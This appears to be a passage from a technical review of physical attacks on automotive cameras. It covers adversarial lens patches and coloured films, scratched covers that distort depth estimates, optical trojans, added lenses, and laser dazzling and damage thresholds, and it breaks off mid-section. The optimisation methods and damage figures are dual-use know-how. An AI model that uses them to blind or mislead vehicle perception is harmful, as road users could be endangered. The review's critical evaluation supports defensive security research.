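For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the patch, put it on a webcam and filmed a computer screen playing the test videos. They used YOLOv5's detections on the videos without a patch as the reference. An object counted towards the fooling rate if the detector no longer reported it, at a threshold of 0.4, when a film covered the lens. Li and colleagues' videos lacked this clean-lens comparison.

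They compared their patch with a random one, which also had eight ovals, and with two plain coloured films:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs hidden | Other objects hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random patch | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The random patch hid about half as many stop signs as the optimised one, so roughly half of the effect came from having any eight coloured blurs in front of the lens. Optimisation raised the share of stop signs hidden by 21.7 percentage points, but the share of other objects hidden by only 2.3 points. This comparison is the best evidence that the four-part loss works, because the random patch hid both kinds of object at nearly the same rate, while the optimised patch hid stop signs twice as often as other objects.

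This estimate of how much of the patch's effect is due to optimisation rather than chance is only approximate, because it depends on a single random patch. If random ovals vary in effect as much as Guesmi and colleagues' unoptimised raindrops did, a different random patch could have made optimisation look considerably more or less important.

Even the optimised patch hid more than a fifth of the other objects. Missing that many cars, pedestrians and traffic lights is a serious fault in a driving system. Zolfi and colleagues emphasise that the detector still found nearly 80% of these objects, but they don't break the figure down by class, so it may have missed pedestrians more or less often than cars.

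The result also depends on the confidence threshold. A sign detected with a confidence of 0.3 counts as hidden at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.25, which Shapira and colleagues give as the usual default for YOLO models. At that default, the patch would probably have hidden fewer signs.

The film, lens and webcam in the test were real, but the street was a video on a screen. No sunlight fell on the lens, so the test could not show how the ovals would look in changing outdoor light.

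### Two different figures of about 42%

In simulation, the patch lowered average precision (AP) on stop signs by 42.47 points, and the printed patch hid 42.27% of stop signs. These figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the printed patch worked as the simulation predicted. Zolfi and colleagues present them side by side and, in their introduction, describe both as decreases in AP.

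The figures measure different things, however. AP covers all thresholds and counts false alarms as well as misses, while the fooling rate counts only misses at one threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes two imaginary detectors that both have an AP of 50%. One finds half the objects and draws no false boxes, and the other finds every object but draws a second, false box beside each one. If an attack had turned a perfect detector into one of these, the fooling rate would be 50% for the first and zero for the second.

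The two tests also scored the detector against different sets of stop signs. The digital test used the signs labelled in the dataset, so any that the detector missed even on clean images lowered its score. The physical test left such signs out. Zolfi and colleagues would have needed the same measure in both tests to check the simulation against the printed patch.

Later papers have sometimes confused the two results. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues, 2024) lists 42.47% as the digital patch's "attack success rate" and compares it with the success rate of its own attack, which is a different measure. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports the two results correctly, as a physical miss rate and a fall in AP.

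### What a hidden sign means for a car

The fooling rate of 42.27% counts appearances of signs in the video, and the same sign appears many times as the car approaches, so the rate does not mean that a car would miss 42% of stop signs. Zolfi and colleagues noticed that the detector found the sign in most scenes, but very late.

The protection a late detection gives depends on the rest of the system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed four recent car models a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the cars still had the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it succeeds at every moment when the car might detect the sign.

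That is much harder than succeeding in nearly half the frames. If a car had five independent chances to detect a sign and the patch had a 42% chance of defeating each one, it would defeat all five only about 1% of the time. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure could be much higher, but it should still be below 42%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% by the usual measures dropped to 6.6% or less.

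Their findings don't transfer directly to the patch, because they tested stickers on signs, not lenses. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs, and only one of those two kept them in memory. That car was also the only one fooled by any of the attacks, so keeping signs in memory doesn't guarantee safety.

Wang and colleagues also count an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it. By that standard, the late detections Zolfi and colleagues saw would be failures of the patch. A late detection can still be dangerous, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. Zolfi and colleagues gave no distances or times, so their results don't show whether a car would have had room to stop.

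### Coloured films on a Tesla

Zolfi and colleagues also put films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. The car's display showed a red traffic light as green when the film was cyan, and the car failed to detect a stop sign when the film was red. They published a video of both demonstrations but did not report how many trials they ran or how often the attacks worked.

These are the most striking results in the work and the easiest to misread, because the films on the car were not the optimised patch. They were a single colour, with no ovals, and were not optimised to spare other objects. Plain films can hide those objects too. In the laboratory, plain red and cyan films each also hid more than 80% of the other objects, an effect Zolfi and colleagues compare to blocking the lens completely.

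The cyan film probably worked by filtering light. It absorbs red light and lets green and blue through, so a red lamp loses most of its brightness and its colour shifts. A red film lets red light through but absorbs much of the green and blue, which would make a stop sign's white letters look more like their red background. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the car's software to produce either effect.

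The demonstrations show that changing the light at the lens can mislead a production car, at least the version that Zolfi and colleagues tested in or before 2020. But the researchers never put the optimised patch on a car, so the evidence for selective hiding comes entirely from the simulation and the webcam.

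## Single patches, scratches and added optics on the lens

The first lens stickers had two drawbacks for an attacker, who needed full access to the target model to design them and could not keep their marks from appearing in every frame. Later work mostly addressed one drawback or the other. An attacker can use a single translucent strip or an added glass lens without knowing the model's internals, but both alter every frame. Scratches and a filter hidden inside the lens do most of their harm only under certain conditions.

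Guesmi and colleagues placed their simulated raindrops by random search, but they narrowed the search with maps of what the classifier attends to, and producing those maps requires access to its internals.

### One strip, designed from the detector's answers

Adversarial Camera Patch, which Tiliwalidi and colleagues first released in December 2023, is a single translucent strip that runs from one edge of the picture to the other. It targets a detector trained on Chinese traffic signs. The attacker submits pictures and sees only the label and confidence score the detector returns.

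Four properties describe the strip: its position, width, colour and opacity. To choose them, Tiliwalidi and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate strips ("particles") through the range of possible designs. Let $\theta_i$ be the current design of candidate $i$ and $v_i$ its velocity, meaning the direction and size of its next change. In each round, the program updates both:

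$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + c_1 r_1 (P_i - \theta_i) + c_2 r_2 (G - \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + v_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the best design this candidate has tried so far, and $G$ is the best any candidate has tried. The other symbols are weights. Each candidate keeps some of its previous direction while moving towards its own best design and the group's. A design is better the more it lowers the detector's confidence in the sign, and the search stops when the detector misses or mislabels the sign.

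In the digital tests, a strip covering a tenth of the picture's width succeeded 40% of the time at an opacity of 0.1 and 94% of the time at 0.3. But the published search works on one picture at a time, so the strip could change from picture to picture, which a film on a real lens can't do. For the widest and most opaque strips, the search needed only 1.23 attempts on average, so almost any such strip would have worked.

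The physical tests used a phone camera with a strip on the lens. Indoors, with printed signs, the fooling rate was 78% over 1,630 frames for one pair of signs and 96% over 4,772 frames for another. Outdoors, with real road signs, Tiliwalidi and colleagues give the rate as 83.31% in the text and 88.31% in a table. The simple average of the rates for their 27 combinations of distance and angle is about 84%, so the lower figure is probably right.

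These rates are far above the 42% for the eight-oval patch. But random ovals had accounted for about half of that patch's effect, and the researchers did not film a random strip for comparison. They also did not measure how many other objects the detector stopped detecting, although the conference version describes preserving those detections as a goal. Success also depended on the detector. In simulation, one strip setting succeeded 98.5% of the time against the sign detector but only 34% and 44% of the time against two detectors of everyday objects.

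### How a scratch turns light into a streak

He and colleagues addressed the second drawback, that the marks are always visible. Their attack, published in June 2026, uses one or more small scratches on the lens or its protective cover. It targets monocular depth estimation, in which a model estimates distances from a single camera's picture.

In ordinary light, the scratch has almost no effect on the image. Like a printed dot, it is out of focus, and diffuse light produces only a weak haze. But when light comes from a compact bright source, such as a headlight, the groove scatters it mainly along one axis, and the blurred spots from all the points along the scratch merge into a long, bright streak.

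The scratch fixes a line across the picture, and the light source determines where on that line the streak appears, which is at the point nearest to the source. The streak also fades as the source moves away from the line. He and colleagues model its relative strength as

$$\eta = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance in the picture between the source and the line, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the streak fades. At a distance of $\sigma$, the streak keeps 61% of its strength. At $2\sigma$ it keeps 14%, and at $3\sigma$ only about 1%.

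The attack therefore works only if a bright, compact light is placed in the picture so that its streak overlaps the target vehicle. Headlights meet this condition at night, and sunlight reflected from bodywork or a windscreen sometimes does by day. Too many lights can spoil the attack, because their streaks cover the vehicle and mask the designed pattern.

When the light comes from the target vehicle, the streak moves with the vehicle, unlike a sticker's marks, and looks like the flare from any worn or dirty lens.

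### What the streak does to estimated distance

A single picture doesn't determine the distance to objects, so depth models rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading, highlights and where an object meets the ground. A streak across a car disturbs several of these cues at once.

He and colleagues used two straight scratches in their main tests. An angle and an offset describe each one, so the search had only four numbers to choose. Like the particle swarm, it needed only the model's outputs. It looked for the scratches $\theta$ that minimise

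$$\frac{s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i(\theta)$$

where $d_i$ is the estimated distance of the target vehicle in frame $i$ of a sequence of $N$ frames. Setting $s=+1$ makes the vehicle seem closer, and $s=-1$ makes it seem farther away. The same scratches have to serve the whole sequence.

They first added simulated streaks to 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings with laser-measured distances. The table gives the night results as percentages of the true distance. A negative number means the vehicle seemed closer.

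| Depth model | Error without scratches | Change, random scratches | Change, "closer" scratches | Change, "farther" scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.23 | −7.81 | −29.12 | +8.52 |
| md4all | +13.92 | −3.30 | −32.43 | +23.00 |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.87 | +6.20 | −8.84 | +35.90 |

The abstract's "32% closer" and "36% farther" are changes in the estimate, not its final error. For a car 20 metres away, md4all would estimate about 22.8 metres on average without scratches, and about 16.3 metres with the "closer" scratches. For MonoDepth2, the "farther" scratches improved the average estimate from 11% too close to 3% too close.

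Random scratches had less effect than designed ones in every case. However, the table averages positive and negative changes, so random scratches with opposite effects partly cancelled out. A single accidental scratch may do more harm than these averages suggest.

An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the camera will capture. He et al. therefore tested scratches on scenes and vehicles not used in the search, at similar distances and angles. The scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, averaging about 61% across the 12 combinations of model, lighting and direction.

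The attacker also has to guess which depth model the system uses. Scratches designed for md4all still made MonoDepth2 estimate that vehicles were 19% closer. But scratches designed for other models increased DCPI-Depth's distance estimates and reduced those of the other two models. An attacker who doesn't know the model could therefore probably cause an error, but not choose whether objects seem closer or farther away.

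Distance estimates from detectors that place objects in three dimensions changed less, by under 9%, perhaps because these detectors use the typical size of a car as a guide. Scratches designed to attack depth models hardly changed these estimates, but they made the detectors miss 13% to 52% of the vehicles.

### Scratched covers in front of real cameras

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, both behind transparent covers, and scratched one cover. They had no measured distances, so they used the distance estimate from the camera with the unscratched cover as the reference. They took the scratches from the nuScenes search without adjusting them for the test site.

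With the vehicle parked, the effect depended strongly on the angle of the light. The largest reported shifts in estimated distance were 10.7% closer by day and 16.9% farther at night, but at many other angles the estimate stayed close to normal. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the detector lost the vehicle in every frame from the scratched camera but in only 6.1% of frames from the clean one. High beams blinded both cameras, so the scratch made no difference.

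When the vehicle drove towards the cameras, the attack worked best at distances of about 15 to 30 metres. In one daytime test, it increased a distance estimate from roughly 20 metres to roughly 26.

Two controls support these results. With clean covers on both cameras, the estimates differed by up to about 1.5% by day and by 3.3% or 5.7% at night, depending on the model. With the scratched cover on but the vehicle's lights off at night, the average change was only +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for the detector, which is the best evidence that the scratch has little effect without a bright light.

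The physical tests did not include a randomly scratched cover as a third control, so they show that scratches can distort estimated distance but give weaker evidence of how much the design mattered. The best evidence for the design's effect is that "closer" and "farther" scratches each moved the detector's estimate in the intended direction by day. All these tests used one white SUV as the target, and none placed a camera behind a windscreen. The model of He and colleagues predicts shorter streaks when the scratched surface is farther from the lens, so the results may not apply to cameras mounted behind a windscreen.

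A second camera did not prevent errors in a test of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates depth by comparing two views. With a scratched cover over one lens, it reported a solid surface about 2 metres away when the real surface was 21 metres away.

### A hidden filter and a trigger in the scene

The "optical trojan" of Boloor and colleagues is triggered by a particular patch in the scene, whereas a scratch needs a bright light to take effect. The attacker, perhaps a dishonest supplier, hides a patterned filter in the aperture, inside the lens. The filter and patch together are meant to make a classifier give a wrong label of the attacker's choice.

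The filter changes the camera's blur so that a point that is out of focus spreads into a copy of the filter's pattern instead of a plain spot. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ is the pattern, the camera records $z = x * k$, where $*$ means replacing every point with the pattern and adding up the overlapping copies. A program alternately adjusted the patches and the filter, rewarding the wrong label when the patch was present and penalising lost accuracy when it was absent.

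In simulated tests on six pairings of a dog, a cat and a truck, the patch alone produced the intended label for 31% of images on average, and adding the filter raised this to 44%. Without any patch, the filter lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 67%. The filter therefore strengthens the attack more than it turns it on or off, since the patch often works without it and the filter alone causes some errors.

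The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must alter the lens and then put a patch in front of it. Boloor and colleagues designed a separate patch for each image, using full knowledge of the classifier. Filters designed for one classifier also worked on others, but less well. *Light Lies* (2021) describes a related attack that also reshapes the blur, but does so by changing the phase of the light across the aperture rather than blocking part of it.

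### A second lens that changes the scale

The best-tested attack with added optics uses an ordinary lens in front of the camera. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, exploit the fact that distant objects look small. A concave lens shrinks a car's image, so the car should seem farther away. A convex lens can enlarge it, so the car should seem closer. If $m_{\text{ori}}$ is the camera's normal magnification and $m_{\text{total}}$ the magnification with the extra lens, a car at distance $d$ should appear to be at

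$$d' = d\left|\frac{m_{\text{ori}}}{m_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

A lens that shrinks the image to two thirds of its size should make a car 10 metres away appear to be 15 metres away. The calculation requires some knowledge of the camera but none of the depth model.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a phone and a camera on an autonomous vehicle, at 6, 9 and 12 metres. They report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure the gap between the model's estimate and the distance the formula predicts, so a lower rate means that the prediction was more accurate, not that the attack was weaker.

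A low rate doesn't prove that the attack worked, either, because some settings should have changed the distance only slightly. On the vehicle's camera, concave lenses raised the estimated distance above normal in all nine settings at 9 metres, but in only one of nine at 6 metres. In the other eight, the car seemed closer, the opposite of the intended effect. Blur is a likely reason, since the extra lens and the camera rarely focus at the same distance. Convex lenses sometimes blurred the car so badly that a detector missed it, and Zhou and colleagues left those cases out of the 29.84%.

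They also simulated a complete driving system, in which the car braked too late and hit the vehicle ahead. They wrote the false distances directly into the simulator's depth map, so the simulation shows what such an error could do to the car but doesn't establish that a real lens would cause it.

### Visibility, persistence and knowledge

| Attack | When the picture changes | How long it lasts | Knowledge of the model in the main tests | Physical test |
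|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single strip (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | Always | Until someone removes the film | Outputs only | Yes |
| Scratches (He and colleagues) | Mainly under compact bright light | Until someone replaces the damaged part | Outputs only, from the attacked model or a substitute | Yes |
| Optical trojan (Boloor and colleagues) | Slight blur always; main effect with the patch | As long as the lens stays in use | Full | No |
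| Added lens (Zhou and colleagues) | Always | Until someone removes the lens | None | Yes |

The attacker needs the least knowledge to use an added lens, but it is the hardest attack to hide. Zhou and colleagues admit that their prototype is noticeable, and a lens that covers only part of the view leaves a circle in the image that differs in scale and sharpness from the rest. Scratches come closest to overcoming both drawbacks of the early stickers, but the attacker has to wait for the right light. Without access to the right model, the attacker also may not be able to choose whether a car seems closer or farther away.

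## How strong light saturates or damages an image sensor

A scratched lens degrades the image only when there is a bright light, but a strong enough light can obscure part of the image even if the lens is flawless. This dazzling usually ends when the light goes out, though a laser can also destroy pixels permanently.

### How a pixel fills and overflows

The charge that light builds up in a pixel consists of electrons, and the most a pixel can hold is called its full-well capacity. Ritt (2019), in *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, calculates the irradiance (light power per unit area) that just fills a pixel by the end of an exposure:

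$$E_{\text{sat}} = \frac{C\,hc/\lambda}{\eta\,A\,t_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in electrons, $hc/\lambda$ is the energy of one photon of wavelength $\lambda$, $\eta$ is the share of photons that free an electron, $A$ is the pixel's light-sensitive area and $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time. In one of Ritt's examples, a pixel holds 6,000 electrons and 48% of photons free an electron, so 12,500 photons fill the pixel.

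Automatic exposure usually lets light from the scene fill the average pixel to about half its maximum value, so the dazzling light only has to add another 6,250 photons to saturate it.

Once a pixel in a CCD is full, further electrons can spill into neighbouring pixels, mainly up and down the column, because the barriers there are low enough to let charge move during readout. This effect, called blooming, produces a bright vertical streak. Many sensors have drains that carry off some of the excess charge. A CMOS sensor has no such column for charge to run along, although some charge and light still leak into adjacent pixels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, note that CCD cameras are generally easier to dazzle than CMOS cameras.

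Very strong light can also leave a dark centre in the brightest part of the glare in an image from a CMOS sensor. Many of these sensors measure each pixel twice, just after emptying it and again after the exposure, and subtract the first value from the second to remove noise. If light refills the pixel before the first measurement, the difference is small and the pixel looks dark. Wang and colleagues saw abnormal "over-saturated" spots on one of their two CMOS cameras and suspected that this double measurement was the cause.

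### How a small spot spreads

A distant laser or small lamp should cover only a few pixels, but its glare can cover much of the picture. Most of this spread happens in the lens, and overflowing charge accounts for little of it on a CMOS sensor.

Even a flawless lens diffracts light. Light passing through a round aperture forms a bright central spot surrounded by rings that become fainter further out. In an ordinary scene the rings are too faint to matter. But if the centre receives a million times the light needed to saturate the sensor, a ring one hundred-thousandth as bright still receives ten times the light needed.

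Microscopic roughness on the glass scatters light, and dirt adds to the scatter. Ritt measured this in cheap and expensive camera lenses. The scattered light faded with angle at a similar rate in all of them, but its overall amount varied widely. Two cameras with the same sensor and aperture can therefore produce considerably different amounts of glare.

Internal reflections add separate spots, called ghosts. Some light bounces back from one glass surface, then forward again from another, and reaches the sensor in the wrong place. If each surface reflects 0.5% of the light, which is typical of a good coating, one part in 40,000 of the light remains after two reflections. A ghost that faint is invisible when the source is a street sign, but one from a laser can still saturate pixels. Ritt's formulas omit these reflections, so they describe the main glare but not the ghosts.

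The same stray light also adds haze outside the saturated area. This haze reduces contrast because it brightens dark pixels more noticeably than bright ones. A vision model may therefore stop detecting an object before the glare saturates the pixels that show it.

### Doubling the diameter takes eight times the irradiance

The average irradiance of the diffraction rings falls with the cube of the distance from the centre. At twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. The saturated area ends where the rings become too weak to fill a pixel, so its diameter $D$ grows with the cube root of the irradiance $I$ at the lens:

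$$D \propto \left(\frac{I}{I_{\text{sat}}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $I_{\text{sat}}$ is a saturation level that depends on the camera and its settings. Doubling the glare's diameter takes eight times the irradiance, and increasing it tenfold takes a thousand times. Shortening the exposure is a limited defence, because cutting it to an eighth only halves the glare's diameter and leaves the rest of the scene an eighth as bright.

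The relation holds for a steady source small enough to act as a point, when the camera is in focus and its settings are fixed. The saturated area must also be wider than the central spot, and diffraction must contribute more light than scatter at the edge of that area. The relation does not cover flickering light, which can saturate bands of rows instead of a disc on a rolling-shutter camera.

Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025), in *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trace the relation between the level of laser light and the size of the saturated spot to experiments on infrared cameras. According to Wang and colleagues, a team led by Ric Schleijpen found in 2007 that the spot's radius followed the cube root of the light level when mid-infrared laser light was weak. At higher levels, the radius came closer to following the square root, which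 the team could not explain.

Scatter is a plausible explanation. With the typical values that Ritt recommends for visible light, scattered light fades with roughly the 2.5th power of the angle, more slowly than the diffraction rings. Scatter therefore dominates far enough from the centre, where doubling the spot's diameter takes only about 5.7 times the irradiance. Ritt's comparison with images from two CMOS cameras is consistent with this, since diffraction alone predicted the size of the smallest spots but scatter had to be included to predict the largest.

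Visible-light cameras also follow the cube-root relationship, at least at relatively low irradiance. In *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, Benoist and Schleijpen (2014) found this when they dazzled CCD cameras with a green laser. Wang and colleagues then tested two CMOS cameras with a green laser over a range of more than nine orders of magnitude. One had a conventional front-illuminated sensor, in which light passes the wiring before it reaches the photodiodes. The other had a back-illuminated sensor, with the wiring behind the photodiodes.

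If the diameter of the saturated area grows with the cube root of irradiance, the area should grow with irradiance to the power of 2/3, or about 0.67. The measured exponent for the area was 0.66 for the back-illuminated camera and 0.73 for the front-illuminated one. The table converts these results to diameters.

| Camera or calculation | Power of irradiance that the diameter follows | Irradiance needed to double the diameter |
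|---|---|---|
| Mid-infrared, low irradiance | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Mid-infrared, higher irradiance | Approaching 1/2 | Approaching 4 times |
| Visible, back-illuminated CMOS | 0.33 | 8.2 times |
| Visible, front-illuminated CMOS | 0.365 | 6.7 times |
| Visible, scatter only (from Ritt's values) | 0.4 | 5.7 times |

The visible-light CMOS results are thus close to the early infrared result at low irradiance, but they don't show the later shift towards the square root. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line (on logarithmic scales) to each camera's data, which can hide a gradual bend. They attribute the front-illuminated camera's steeper slope to scatter from the wiring, which is reasonable but is based on one camera of each type.

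They also report that it took 25% more light to saturate nearly the whole frame of the back-illuminated camera. This is weaker evidence, because the two irradiances they give for this are four and five times the top of their stated test range.

### Laser beams and lamps

A lamp spreads its light over a wide cone, so at twice the distance the same light covers four times the area and the irradiance falls to a quarter. The diameter of the glare shrinks much more slowly. If the lamp is small enough for the cube-root relation to apply, doubling the distance reduces the diameter by only 37%, and halving the diameter requires 2.8 times the distance.

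A laser beam starts narrow and widens slowly. If $d_0$ is its diameter where it leaves the laser and $\Phi$ is its angle of spread in radians, its diameter at distance $z$ is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{d_0^2 + \Phi^2 z^2}$$

In one of Ritt's examples, a laser beam is 1.25 millimetres wide at the start and about 5.6 millimetres wide after 10 metres. Its irradiance falls by about a third between 1 and 2 metres, compared with three quarters for a lamp. Much further away, the beam's width comes mostly from its spread, and its irradiance also falls with the square of distance. The laser still has an advantage at long range because its beam is so narrow. At 100 metres it is only 5.5 centimetres wide, so a single lens can collect a large share of its power, whereas almost all of a lamp's light misses the camera.

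A lens can focus a laser beam to a spot a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A lamp has a visible size, so its image does too, and no lens can make that image brighter than the lamp's surface. An ordinary lamp can therefore dazzle a camera but is much less likely than a laser to damage it.

### When the damage is permanent

A dazzled pixel works again once the light is gone and the sensor has cleared the excess charge, although automatic exposure may take a little longer to recover. Permanent damage usually comes from heat. Westgate and James (2022) explain in *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays* that a focused laser can break electrical connections on the chip or fuse parts that should be separate.

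Saturating a pixel takes far less light than damaging it. Ritt's figures imply a factor of about 100 billion for a pixel that holds up to 6,000 electrons and is exposed for a hundredth of a second, using a damage threshold measured on a different CMOS sensor. Ritt calculates that damage could come before saturation only in exposures shorter than a ten-trillionth of a second, which no ordinary camera can achieve.

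The gap between saturation and damage is much smaller when a light blanks out the whole picture. By the cube-root relation, making the saturated spot a thousand times as wide takes a billion times the irradiance, and the centre of the spot receives that increase too. Ritt notes that, in practice, a laser can usually saturate every pixel of a camera without damaging it, but the pixels at the centre then have a small fraction of the safety margin they have with a small spot.

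The table gives thresholds at the sensor's surface, after the lens has focused the light. They are measured in total energy per square centimetre for pulses and power per square centimetre for continuous light. *Camera sensor damage*, a guide by the laser-show industry's trade association, ILDA, gives the figures for continuous light on a colour CCD. The figure for picosecond pulses, which last trillionths of a second, comes from Schwarz and Ritt.

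| Exposure | Sensor | Threshold at the sensor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picosecond pulses | CCD and CMOS | About 0.01 J/cm² | Schwarz and Ritt |
| One nanosecond pulse, green | CCD and CMOS | 0.077 J/cm² | Westgate and James |
| One nanosecond pulse, infrared (1064 nm) | One CMOS sensor | 0.34 J/cm² | Westgate and James |
| Continuous, 0.1 to 0.25 seconds | Colour CCD | About 16,000 W/cm² | ILDA |
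| Continuous, 5 to 10 seconds | Colour CCD | About 9,000 W/cm² | ILDA |
| Continuous, 1 second, green | One CMOS sensor | 73,000 W/cm² | Ritt, citing Schwarz and colleagues |

These thresholds are also defined differently. Westgate and James give the energy at which a pulse has a 95% chance of causing some damage, while Ritt estimates where damage begins.

#### Exposure time

At 73,000 watts per square centimetre, continuous light delivers nearly a million times as much energy in one second as the green nanosecond pulse. The pulse needs so little energy to do damage because the heat has no time to spread through the chip. While it lasts, its power is about 100 times that of the continuous light. With continuous light, heat flows away almost as fast as it arrives, so the CCD's damage threshold falls by less than half between a quarter of a second and 10 seconds. *Modelled and experimental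 laser-induced sensor damage thresholds to continuous wave infrared sources* (2018) found that a simple heating model closely matched measurements for exposures of microseconds or longer.

This exposure time is how long the laser hits the sensor, not the camera's shutter setting. An electronic shutter only controls when the pixels collect charge and does not block the laser from reaching the chip. A faster electronic shutter therefore reduces dazzling but does not protect against damage.

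#### Focusing

Westgate and James calculate that a lens can make light a million or more times as intense at the sensor as at the front glass. Ritt's formula implies that, for lenses with the same f-number, the irradiance a camera can safely receive falls with the square of the focal length. This is because a longer lens has a wider opening but focuses the light into a spot of the same size. A camera whose lens has four times the focal length can therefore safely receive only a sixteenth of the irradiance.

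ILDA concludes from its thresholds that the light from a common 5-milliwatt laser pointer is well below the level that damages a sensor. It assumes that the camera's lens concentrates light about as much as the human eye does, roughly 1,200 times in its example. Many camera lenses concentrate light more than that, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every camera.

#### Wavelength

Silicon absorbs green light much more strongly than infrared at 1064 nanometres. When Westgate and James tested a CMOS sensor at both wavelengths, it took about five times as much infrared energy as green to damage it, even with the infrared-blocking filter removed. Weak green pulses mostly damaged the green pixels, because the colour filters on the red and blue pixels absorbed enough of the light to protect them.

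#### From one pixel to the whole sensor

Damage to the first pixels began at similar energies in all the sensors that Westgate and James tested, but the energy needed to destroy a sensor varied greatly. Stronger pulses damaged clusters of pixels, then whole rows or columns, and finally the entire sensor. Complete failure took about 2 to 3 joules per square centimetre for the CCDs, around 10 for the front-illuminated CMOS sensors and around 1,000 for the back-illuminated ones. The researchers think the back-illuminated sensors withstood more because their circuitry lies beneath the light-sensitive layer. For a vision system, losing a row or column is more serious than losing a few pixels, since the damage crosses the whole picture.

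### Cameras damaged by lidar

Most public reports of laser damage to cameras involve accidents with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In January 2019, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, the roboticist Jit Ray Chowdhury photographed a car with lidars made by the start-up AEye. Every picture he took afterwards had two bright purple spots with horizontal and vertical lines running from them, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Man Says CES Lidar's Laser Was So Powerful It Wrecked His Camera*. The spots remained with the lens cap on, which rules out glare or a dirty lens. The lines resemble the row and column damage in the laboratory tests.

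AEye's chief executive, Luis Dussan, confirmed that its lidars could damage camera sensors but said they posed no danger to eyes. The company offered Chowdhury a new camera. Nobody appears to have tested the lidar on a second camera under controlled conditions, so the evidence for the link is the timing, the pattern of damage and the company's admission.

A case from May 2025 is better documented because the damage was caught on video. PetaPixel reports in *Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor* (2025) that a Reddit user filmed the roof-mounted lidar of a Volvo EX90 with an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Coloured specks appeared where the lidar had been in the picture and stayed there as the lidar moved across the frame, whereas glare would have moved with the light. Ismail (2025) explains in *Volvo EX90’s Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone’s Camera* that the specks vanished when the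 user zoomed out because the phone switched to another lens with its own, undamaged sensor.

Volvo had already warned owners not to point a camera directly at the lidar, and it told Ismail that close-ups were the problem. Lidar News' *iPhone Camera Damaged by Laser Scanner* (2025) had described another iPhone damaged by an EX90's lidar in January, apparently also during close-ups. The reviewer Marques Brownlee later reported the same kind of damage to an iPhone 16 Pro, according to Wccftech's *iPhone 16 Pro Camera Permanently Damaged By Car LiDAR*.

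A lidar can be safe for eyes and still damage a camera. The EX90's lidar works at 1550 nanometres, and the front of the eye absorbs this light before it reaches the retina, so such lidars can safely emit more power than those at 905 nanometres, according to Laser Focus World's *Safety questions raised about 1550 nm lidar*. A camera's glass lens lets much of this light through. *Longwave LIDAR burns out camera sensor* reports that most cameras have filters for near-infrared light such as 905 nanometres but not for these longer wavelengths, which the sensor barely detects. The picture may therefore show little sign of the beam before the first pixels fail. The laboratory thresholds in the table are for shorter wavelengths, so they can't show how close a phone must be to such a lidar to be damaged.

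It is also unclear how common these accidents are. In October 2026, Российская газета's *Baza* (2026) relayed the Russian outlet Baza's claim that repair requests for burnt-out cameras had risen by 30% in a year because of lidars on Chinese cars, but the sensors could have burnt out for other reasons. In *Китайские автомобили могут повредить камерам смартфонов?* (2026), from the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru, experts dismissed the danger as a scare story.

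None of these reports describes damage to a car's own camera. Ismail suggests that reversing cameras are safe because they usually have ultra-wide-angle lenses. That fits Ritt's formula, since such lenses are short and typically have small openings, but it gives less reason to think that the longer lenses some cars use to see far down the road are safe.

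## Blinding tests on driver-assistance cameras

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues shone cheap lamps and a small red laser into a camera made for cars. They reported in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* that one lamp blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds and that the camera never recovered from the laser. Both results come from a laboratory bench and may not hold for a moving car.

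The camera was part of the MobilEye C2-270, a driver-assistance system that sits on the windscreen below the rear-view mirror. It monitors the gap to the vehicle ahead, warns of pedestrians and lane departures, and dims the headlights for oncoming traffic, but it does not brake or steer.

### Steady light in a dim room

To test steady blinding, Petit and colleagues pointed the camera at a checkerboard and placed each lamp 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres away. The room was either dark (0 lux) or at 250 lux, a little dimmer than a typical office.

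Petit and colleagues measured the effect with histograms, which count how many pixels in a picture have each of 256 levels of grey. They calculated the correlation between the histogram with the light off and the histogram with it on. A correlation of 1 means the two have the same shape, and a value near zero means they have little in common. The table gives the results at full power.

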